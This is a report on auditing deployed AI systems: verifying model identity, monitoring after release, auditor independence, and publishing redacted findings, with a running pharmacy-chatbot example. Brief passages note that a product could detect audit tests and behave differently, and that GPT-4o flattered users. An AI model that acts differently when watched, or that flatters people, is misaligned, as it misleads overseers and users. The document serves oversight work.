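Other methods check individual answers. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations while it writes, and a checker with the same model can tell whether somebody altered the model or the prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compare each word with the one a trusted copy of the model would have written using the same random numbers, allowing for tiny rounding differences between machines. Their method separated a coarsely rounded model from the original almost perfectly. Both methods need the weights and the full prompt, so an embedded evaluator could use them but an ordinary customer of a closed model could not. Goyal and colleagues found that final answers alone are weak evidence when the company might tamper with them.

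### Provable inference

Running a trained model is called inference. With provable inference, a company attaches a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the checker doesn't need the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which works in three steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, as the pharmacy chain did for its secret scoring numbers.
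2. When the model has answered a request, a separate program repeats the calculation in whole numbers and produces a zero-knowledge proof.
3. The checker compares the proof with the commitment, the request and the answer.

The evaluators would confirm that the commitment matches the weights they tested and include it in their audit report. Buyers could then check that the answers they get come from the same weights. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* were strongly interested in this use and considered it technically feasible with current methods.

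*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

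Proving every answer would be too expensive for any company, but auditors need only a random sample. If the proofs show that 300 sampled answers all came from the audited model, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all answers came from another model. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, proving 300 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 chip around 47 minutes. The company must send its answers before it learns which ones the auditors will check.

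The proofs are weaker than this calculation assumes. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a FlashProve proof by default checks only the token the model ranks most likely to come next, though an optional setting checks every token of an answer by a looser rule. A cheaper model will often choose the same next token, so the auditors might need several times as many proofs. FlashProve also does not check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words. Its whole-number version of the model picks a different top token from the usual 16-bit version in 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. If a company served the usual version, these mismatches would hide a substitution that affected 1% of answers, so the company would have to serve the whole-number version instead.

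Anthropic's team had the protocol's mathematics checked by computer but, as Pogorelec points out, does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all agree. Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system.

Two independent projects try to close some of these gaps. Solberg's own system, Sable, produces proofs that cover a whole answer, including the random choices and the point where it stops. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens, a proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable does not hide the weights, which would leak after roughly 20,000 proofs, so it suits auditors of models whose weights are already public. Song's system also covers hidden instructions and checks random parts of the calculation the company actually ran. At its default settings, it tolerates faults in just under half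 of the computing, and the full proofs so far are for small models.

| Method | What it can show | What the checker needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The program came from the reviewed code | Source code and the same tools | Does not cover settings on a server |
| Hash | A file has not changed since the audit | The file and a trusted device | Does not show that the server uses that file |
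| Statistical signature | The service differs from a trusted copy on average | Many answers from each | Misses occasional substitution |
| Fingerprint of calculations | One answer came from the expected model | Weights and full prompt | Unavailable to customers of closed models |
| Enclave attestation | Which program a chip loaded | Trust in the chip's maker and in whoever guards the machine | Physical attacks |
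| Provable inference | One answer is consistent with committed weights | Commitment and proof | Cost; usually leaves out filters, tools and instructions |

The pharmacy chain could begin with the inexpensive methods. It can use a reproducible build for its own programs, record the hashes of its filters and instructions, and require its supplier by contract to keep the model version fixed. The auditors then mainly have to trust the supplier to run the version it names.

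### Changes that end an audit's validity

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes such as configuration drift may make some of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met.

Small changes have caused large failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, although it had done well in the company's tests before release. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Ordinary software is also vulnerable. In July 2024 a faulty data file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about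 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft had certified the program that read the file, but the certification did not cover the data files.

Repeating a whole audit after every change would be wasteful. A workable rule is to cancel only the findings whose evidence depended on the part that changed. The following list applies this rule to the pharmacy's assistant.

| Change after release | Findings that lapse | What to repeat |
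|---|---|---|
| New model, or more training of the old one | Everything learned from the assistant's behaviour | All behavioural tests and attacks; the review of the order-checking program still stands |
| Same model with more coarsely rounded weights | Behavioural findings, until fixed tests give the same results | The fixed tests, then the rest if the results differ |
| New tool or source of data, such as web search | Findings on privacy, misuse and anything the tool can affect | The map of data flows and tests with hidden instructions |
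| Relaxed or removed filter | Findings on the harms it blocked | Tests of those harms with the new filter |
| New instructions to the model | Behavioural findings, until fixed tests give the same results | The fixed tests and a short round of attacks |
| Change to the program that checks orders | The finding on refills | Code review and the 3,000 test orders |
| New language or group of customers | Failure rates | New conversations that resemble theirs |
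| Newly published attack | Findings on resistance to attack | The attack and variations on it |
| New colours or page layout | None, if the hashes of the audited parts match | Nothing, unless a warning has become harder to see |

A published attack can make a finding invalid even if the product hasn't changed. The report therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes. A year may be reasonable for the order-checking program, but it is far too long for findings about resistance to jailbreaks.

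The company shouldn't decide alone which changes are minor. It could keep a log of every change to the audited parts, with hashes, and give the auditors access. Emergency repairs are an exception, because waiting for an auditor may leave a dangerous fault in place. The company should make the repair, tell the auditors the same day, and then have the affected tests repeated.

### Periodic re-audits and continuous monitoring

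Re-audits at fixed intervals leave long gaps. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, a yearly audit finds it after six months on average, and a quarterly one after about six weeks. Underwriters Laboratories has long narrowed such gaps by sending inspectors unannounced to factories that make certified goods. Inspectors could make similar visits to a software company and compare the hashes of the software on its servers with those in the audit report.

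Automated monitoring can find some changes overnight. Suppose the pharmacy's auditors run 300 fresh test conversations about combinations of medicines every night and raise an alarm at eight or more failures. At the permitted failure rate of 1%, they would expect three failures a night and about four false alarms a year. If an update raised the rate to 3%, they would have a 68% chance of noticing on the first night and about 90% by the second. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but create more false alarms to investigate.

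Monitoring finds only the problems its tests cover. The nightly test conversations would not reveal a new way into another customer's account, or a manager who has begun to ignore complaints. The product may also start to detect the tests, or the company may treat the auditors' accounts differently, so the auditors need to vary both the tests and the accounts. Reading real conversations instead avoids that problem but shows the auditors customers' medical details, so they need consent or must carefully remove names.

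Brundage and colleagues recommend combining deep periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, with reviews after a new release or serious incident and automated monitoring of settings and behaviour. For the pharmacy, this could mean a yearly audit, a targeted one whenever the model or its tools change, and the nightly tests. The contract should require alarms to go to the auditors and the company at the same time, because a company that receives them first can adjust the tests or explain away the failures before anyone else knows.

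## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

An auditor may have the access, time and skill to find a serious fault and still have reasons to play it down. In most audits, the company that would suffer from a harsh report also chooses the auditor, pays them and decides whether to hire them again.

Suppose the pharmacy chain pays an audit firm $200,000 a year. If a harsh report raises the chance that the chain will switch firms the next year from 10% to 60%, it costs the auditors $100,000 in expected fees for that year alone. A lenient report mainly harms the chain's customers, who don't pay the auditors and may never learn what went wrong. The auditors can protect their income without lying, just by giving the assistant the benefit of the doubt on a few borderline conversations or describing a fault in milder words.

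A company can also get a lenient report from honest auditors by shopping around. Suppose five firms each have a 20% chance of passing a particular unsafe product, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can hire them one after another and publish only a pass has a 67% chance of getting one (1 − 0.8⁵).

### Money, careers, friends and access

An auditor may have financial ties to the company beyond its fee, such as owning shares in it, selling it advice or being one of its large customers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, is wary of firms that evaluate safeguards they helped to design, since any fault they report may be their own. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in strict rules that exclude less established competitors.

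Career ties can bias an audit because the people who can assess an advanced AI model are often people its developer would like to hire. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be agreeable, and one who has just left it may be judging former colleagues. Friendships, romantic relationships and shared offices have a similar effect, and they are harder to find than payments because they leave no financial record.

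An auditor can also depend on the company for access. A research group that takes no money may still need to see unreleased models to do its work, and the company can stop inviting it. Whoever organises an audit should ask about each of these ties separately, because a firm with no shares in the company can still employ many of its former staff.

### An experiment with Indian factories

The best evidence on how much payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditors, who were supposed to visit in three seasons, take measurements and report to the factory and the state regulator.

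The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose certification for filing an inaccurate report. Even so, the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

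Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. Half of them, picked at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
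2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Everyone knew the percentage but not which factories the agency would visit.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

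Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below it, presumably because very low readings would have attracted more attention. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new system reduced that error by 50% to 70%.

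Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully for the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better group of auditors. The researchers measured pollution at all the factories about six months after the last audit visit, and it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations in the group with the new system. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

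Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. Certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of removal, all of which people now propose for software auditors, do little if nobody checks the reports. The old system already had all three, and nearly three in ten audits were still false.

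### What carries over to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict of interest is the same in software, but the remedy is harder to copy.

A second inspector can measure the same chimney and expect roughly the same reading. Some software tests can be checked in the same way. A second firm could rerun 600 of the pharmacy's 3,000 test orders, or regrade a fifth of the conversations. But an open-ended search for weaknesses gives different results even when everyone is honest. The ten professionals who attacked a university network, for example, mostly found different faults, so a mismatch between two such searches is weak evidence about the first auditor.

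For that kind of work, a supervisor could test the auditors by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This would be awkward in a factory, but an engineer sworn to secrecy could add a back door to the auditors' test copy of a program in an afternoon and remove it afterwards.

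Re-checks also deter cheating better in a large market. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of at least one re-check. At the same rate, a firm that does two large AI audits a year and falsifies both has only a 36% chance, so a supervisor would have to re-check nearly every audit. Random assignment is also harder in a small market. It works when many auditors can do the job equally well, but few can assess a frontier AI model, and some of those also work for the developer's rivals.

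The pharmacy chain could still copy much of the Gujarat system without a regulator. Its board could name five qualified firms, pick one at random, and have a lawyer hold the whole fee from the day the audit begins. A second firm would repeat a random sample of the tests. The contract could bar both firms from other work for the chain for two years. This would be weaker than the Gujarat system because the chain would still choose the five candidates, but the selected firm would have much less to gain from a lenient report.

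### When the company pays

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and governments often require it for equipment they buy. The product's maker writes a document stating what the product protects and against whom, then chooses a licensed laboratory and pays it to test the product against that document. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which about 30 countries recognise. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that this arrangement encourages companies to look for the most lenient laboratory.

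In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that Infineon security chips had been producing weak encryption keys for at least five years, which let an attacker work out a secret key from the public one. The software that made the keys had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but the researchers found the flaw without its source code, by studying the keys themselves. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. It is unclear whether the evaluation laboratory was lenient, lacked the right mathematicians or was never asked to check how the software built its keys. In any case, a certificate from a paid laboratory had given governments unwarranted confidence in the chips.

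AI developers have begun to pay evaluators on a much larger scale. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If it wrote an unwelcome report, it could therefore lose its fees and the return on its own investment, and damage its relationship with an important supplier. Anthropic's openness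 about the payment problem helps readers judge the reports but doesn't reduce these risks to Accenture.

### Boeing's delegated certification

A regulator can also delegate checks to the company's own employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on engineers at aircraft makers to do part of its work. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to the agency. Under an arrangement that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected the engineers and its managers supervised them.

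Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

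In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. A committee of the US House of Representatives later published the results. These employees had the expertise and the access, but their careers depended on the company whose aircraft they were checking. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve each employee who does this work.

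Congress did not end the arrangement, partly because of the cost. The acting head of the FAA had told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A government that wanted to test all important software would have the same difficulty, which is one reason private auditors are likely to keep most of the work.

### Other ways to pay

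In a pooled fund, companies share the cost of inspections and don't choose who inspects them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects all their plants. They had a strong common interest in its success, since another accident anywhere could have ended the industry. But the institute keeps its reports confidential, and it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The government's nuclear regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room.

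Under South Korean rules that took effect in 2020, many companies choose their own auditor for six years and must then accept one that the financial regulator assigns for three. Companies have complained about higher fees and about auditors who don't know their industry. The same mismatch could easily occur if a regulator assigned a bank specialist to an AI developer.

Insurers have a direct interest in accurate inspections because they pay for accidents. In the 18th century, London's marine insurers produced a register that graded the condition of ships. Near the end of the century they began to grade ships partly by where they were built, which favoured those from the Thames. Shipowners were so angry that they started a rival register, and the two merged only in 1834, after both had run short of money. An insurer can make a profit with rough rules that are right on average, even if they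 are unfair to individual ships. An insurer also cares mainly about the losses it covers. A pharmacy chain's policy, for example, might pay nothing to a woman whose former husband learned what medication she takes.

Buyers can also pay for audits. Most credit rating agencies charge the companies they rate, but a few charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated company had more business at stake, which is fairly good evidence that fees influence ratings. Payment by buyers doesn't guarantee honesty, though. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, from some kinds of official rating for 18 months because it had misstated its experience when it registered.

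Charities and rich donors pay for METR's assessments of AI developers. METR's *Updates* list around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Donors can support work that no client would buy, but their funding can also disappear. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which had a $1.25 million grant from the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the centre decided to return the grant because it believed the money belonged to the exchange's customers.

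A government can also test products itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. This removes the fee, but testers can still have other ties to the company. In 2010 the inspector general of the US Department of the Interior reported that a federal inspector had carried out four inspections of one company's offshore oil platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

| Arrangement | What might still make the auditor lenient | Where it works best |
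|---|---|---|
| Company pays | Fear of losing the next contract | Narrow claims that a second firm can re-check |
| Pooled industry fund | Loyalty to the industry, especially if reports are secret | Industries in which one accident hurts every company |
| Regulator assigns | Hopes of other work from the company | Large markets with many capable auditors |
| Insurer or buyer pays | Indifference to harms that cost the payer nothing | Harms that lead to claims or lost sales |
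| Philanthropy pays | Donors' interests; need for the company's cooperation | New methods and questions nobody will pay to answer |
| Government tests | Political pressure; inspectors' future jobs | Secret subjects and harms on a national scale |

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators such as METR in the company, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do such a job, for four reasons.

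The most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they would check. METR has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which may be worth millions of dollars. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

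Gyges also traces METR's funding further back. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR came from, and it also financed a RAND programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits this can't be proved.

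METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR also says that it does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and that it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. It acknowledges that it uses companies' models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering. The rule on donations, as METR states it, covers employees but not investors, so it does not settle the question about Coefficient Giving. Rules about money also don't deal with friendship. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try.

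Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition but less clearly meets the second, because it uses Anthropic's models for free and needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building. Anthropic also claims less for embedded evaluators than Amodei did. It says that they make its accountability easier to verify, and that it remains responsible for the models' safety.

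METR's record is better evidence than either side's description of it. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR probably would not have published either finding if it only wanted to please its friends.

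These reviews do not resolve Gyges's concerns about size or authority. METR could disagree in public, but it could not make Anthropic change a decision or publish the evidence that Anthropic had redacted. METR had once described its role more modestly, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. The comparison with bank supervisors is therefore misleading, but the reviews are still worth having. Accenture could supply the staff METR lacks, though it has the financial ties that METR has mostly avoided. Gyges suggests that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. That would be cheap and useful for any evaluator with friends at the companies it assesses.

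### Who audits the auditors

After Enron falsified its accounts, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. An audit firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick particular audits, read the files and question the staff. If the work is bad enough, the board can fine a firm or ban it. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board.

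In 46% of the audits that the board inspected in 2023, the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. The board often picks risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Checking auditors' qualifications only when they registered would not have revealed these failures.

The same law made committees of independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring auditors. It also introduced a cooling-off period, which bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. But companies still pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not require companies to rotate audit firms, although three former SEC chairmen had recommended it.

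The supervisor also needs protection from career ties to the firms it supervises. Between 2015 and 2017, board employees who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG, or wanted to, gave it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then revised the files for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal exams.

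A supervisor's strongest penalty is to remove an auditor. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers, whose fraudulent work had affected more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find other auditors, which they could do because the United States has hundreds of registered firms. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI, so a supervisor would probably hesitate to remove one, since that might leave some developers with no auditor.

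No comparable body exists for AI auditors. Desai points out that the White House accord, in which developers promised outside audits, does not specify who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Brundage and colleagues want their "auditor of auditors" to be a nonprofit. Final government approval of its standards would give it authority, and as a private organisation it could update them faster than a government department could. Auditors would be accredited at several levels and in separate specialities, so that a firm approved to test cybersecurity could not automatically assess biological risks. They would have to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between the industry and auditing in either direction. Standard contracts would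 make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Researchers and auditors who followed good practice would get some legal protection.

In the meantime, the paper proposes that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are. This could start without a law. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. These organizations would get more work if audits became common, but they would also be subject to the supervision.

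The accounting profession has started with something smaller. In 2026 the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company announced a joint offering. It combines a SOC 2 examination, the review of internal controls that METR has also undergone, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter as risks change. Desai welcomes the combination. Accountants are used to rules about independence and evidence, and the testers know how AI agents fail, so each can cover a weakness of the other. But frequent tests don't protect against a lenient tester, so buyers should still ask who chose the firm and who paid it.

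### Putting a panel together

A single firm may lack some of the skills needed to audit an important product, in which case Brundage and colleagues suggest that it subcontract or form a consortium. A panel above the testers can also decide what their results mean and sign the report. The pharmacy chain's panel might have a chair with audit experience, a code reviewer, an AI red-teamer, a pharmacist, a specialist in suicide prevention and two patient representatives.

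A range of skills matters more on an audit panel than a large number of members. If each of five reviewers independently has a 60% chance of noticing a danger, at least one will notice it 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But five programmers who know nothing about blood thinners may all miss the same dangerous answer about them. A panel becomes slow beyond about seven members, because more pairs of people may need to settle a disagreement. Seven people make 21 pairs, and fifteen make 105. The panel can ask other specialists for written advice without giving them a vote.

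The chain should not choose the patients' representatives itself, because it will be tempted to pick satisfied customers. A patients' organisation could nominate one, and a charity that supports victims of domestic abuse could nominate the other. The charity's nominee would think of the former husband long before an engineer did. Both representatives need payment for their time and a briefing on how the assistant works. Two members out of seven can be outvoted, so each should have the right to add a harm to the scope.

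For the remaining seats, the chain and the patients' organisation could each strike names from a longer list, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do. In the panel's first week, every member should declare any ties to the chain or the model's developer, and the report should include these declarations.

Panel members tend to adjust their views to those of the most senior or most confident member. To reduce this, each member can write down a verdict on every claim before the first discussion. The report should then give the final votes, and anyone in the minority should be able to publish a statement in it, subject only to the same redactions as the rest. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, threatened to take his name off its report unless it included his own observations. The commission printed them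 as an appendix, in which he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers.

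## Reporting findings and deciding on release

An audit changes a product only if the right people read the findings and act on them. Between the last test and the launch, the company has several legitimate chances to comment on the report, and it can misuse each of them to weaken the result.

### From the draft to the launch

The pharmacy chain could finish its audit in six weeks, as in this timetable.

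| Week | Step | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditors send the draft to the product team and the board's safety committee on the same day | Auditors |
| 1–2 | The chain points out factual errors, with evidence, and starts repairs | Auditors |
| 3–4 | The auditors repeat the tests that the assistant failed | Auditors |
| 5 | The chain proposes redactions for the public version | A neutral lawyer, if the two sides disagree |
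| 6 | The committee reads the full report and decides whether to launch | Committee |
| Launch day | The chain publishes the public version with its own written response | Auditors for the report, the chain for its response |

The directors should get the draft report when the managers do. Otherwise the managers can negotiate over the wording before the directors have seen the original.

A company may fairly object that the auditors tested the wrong version or misread a log, but it should do so in writing, and the auditors should keep a list of the changes they make. METR (2025) disclosed one such change in a review of the methods OpenAI had used to assess its gpt-oss models. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft because it considers drafts confidential. The removal didn't change METR's conclusions, but the comparison had been part of METR's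 account of how OpenAI followed up one of its recommendations, so readers lost a little evidence of how the company responds to criticism.

METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. According to Sato, who works at METR, the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. The redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Sato thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. A regulator that plans to rely on an audit should expect stricter terms.

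The number of repeat tests depends on how often the fault appeared. If an attack worked in 20% of attempts before the repair, 14 failed attempts are enough to show that the rate has fallen, because an unrepaired product would resist all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). If it worked in 2% of attempts, the auditors need 149 failed attempts. They should include variations the engineers haven't seen, and rerun some tests the assistant passed before the repair, in case the repair broke something else. If a repair comes too late for a retest, the auditors should report the fix as the company's claim, which no outsider has checked.

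The board needs the full report, and a regulator usually needs nearly as much. The public version leaves out secrets but should give readers the same overall impression. A company can fail at this without writing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders can notice such a difference only if they see both versions. Anthropic had also shared both versions of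 an earlier report with METR, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

A heavily redacted report can still be informative, as METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 shows. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could still publish its main estimates and the reasons for some of its doubts.

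Bot Mutiny summarises the figures. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or three. The main measurement is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure could arise because Anthropic's older scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

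Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR disclosed the redactions in a summary above the findings, in its table of important evidence, and in notes at the relevant points in the text. It states that these descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

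A reader can still conclude that informed outsiders think Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, that the published measurements point the same way, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, writes in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agrees. This adds some support, since Anthropic has seen all the evidence, though a reputation for rapid progress may also help it with investors. The 80% figure is much less useful, because METR itself calls it substantially uncertain and outsiders can't tell how the hidden evidence bears on it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that even the full version is based on partial access, because METR could not search Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased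 models without restriction.

White was replying to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science and had asked for the unredacted report. White refused on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it worries that competitors will learn from the material, but a few MPs or their advisers could read it in a supervised room without taking a copy. They might not understand all of it, but they could choose an expert to read it for them.

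Auditors can also judge the redactions themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons. But a company that writes its own risk report can leave evidence out without redacting anything, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a reader is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February report, but that report relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that material.

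The contract should list the permitted reasons for a redaction, such as a working attack, a trade secret or a patient's name. The report should state the reason for each redaction, and an approximate figure can often replace a confidential one. If a pharmacy chain won't let the auditors publish that its software assistant handles 10,312 refills a day, they can write "about 10,000", which is precise enough for a reader to estimate how many errors to expect.

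### Publication rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, while the company's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is supposed to be able to redact only narrow categories of information, but it could redact anything non-public from the November assessment. METR had begun that assessment in August, before the announcement, which may explain the broader right to redact. METR's next report should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

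OpenAI's assessors also publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The detailed terms differ. Transluce published its terms, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's.

| Evaluator and company | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it | Other limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | Any non-public information | That Anthropic used its right, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed | None stated in the redaction summary |
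| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

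Apollo's ban on removing unfavourable findings is worth copying, although a company can usually find another reason to call an unfavourable finding confidential. The rule about staff conversations is a bigger problem. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a test and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined but, without other proof, could not report what the engineer said.

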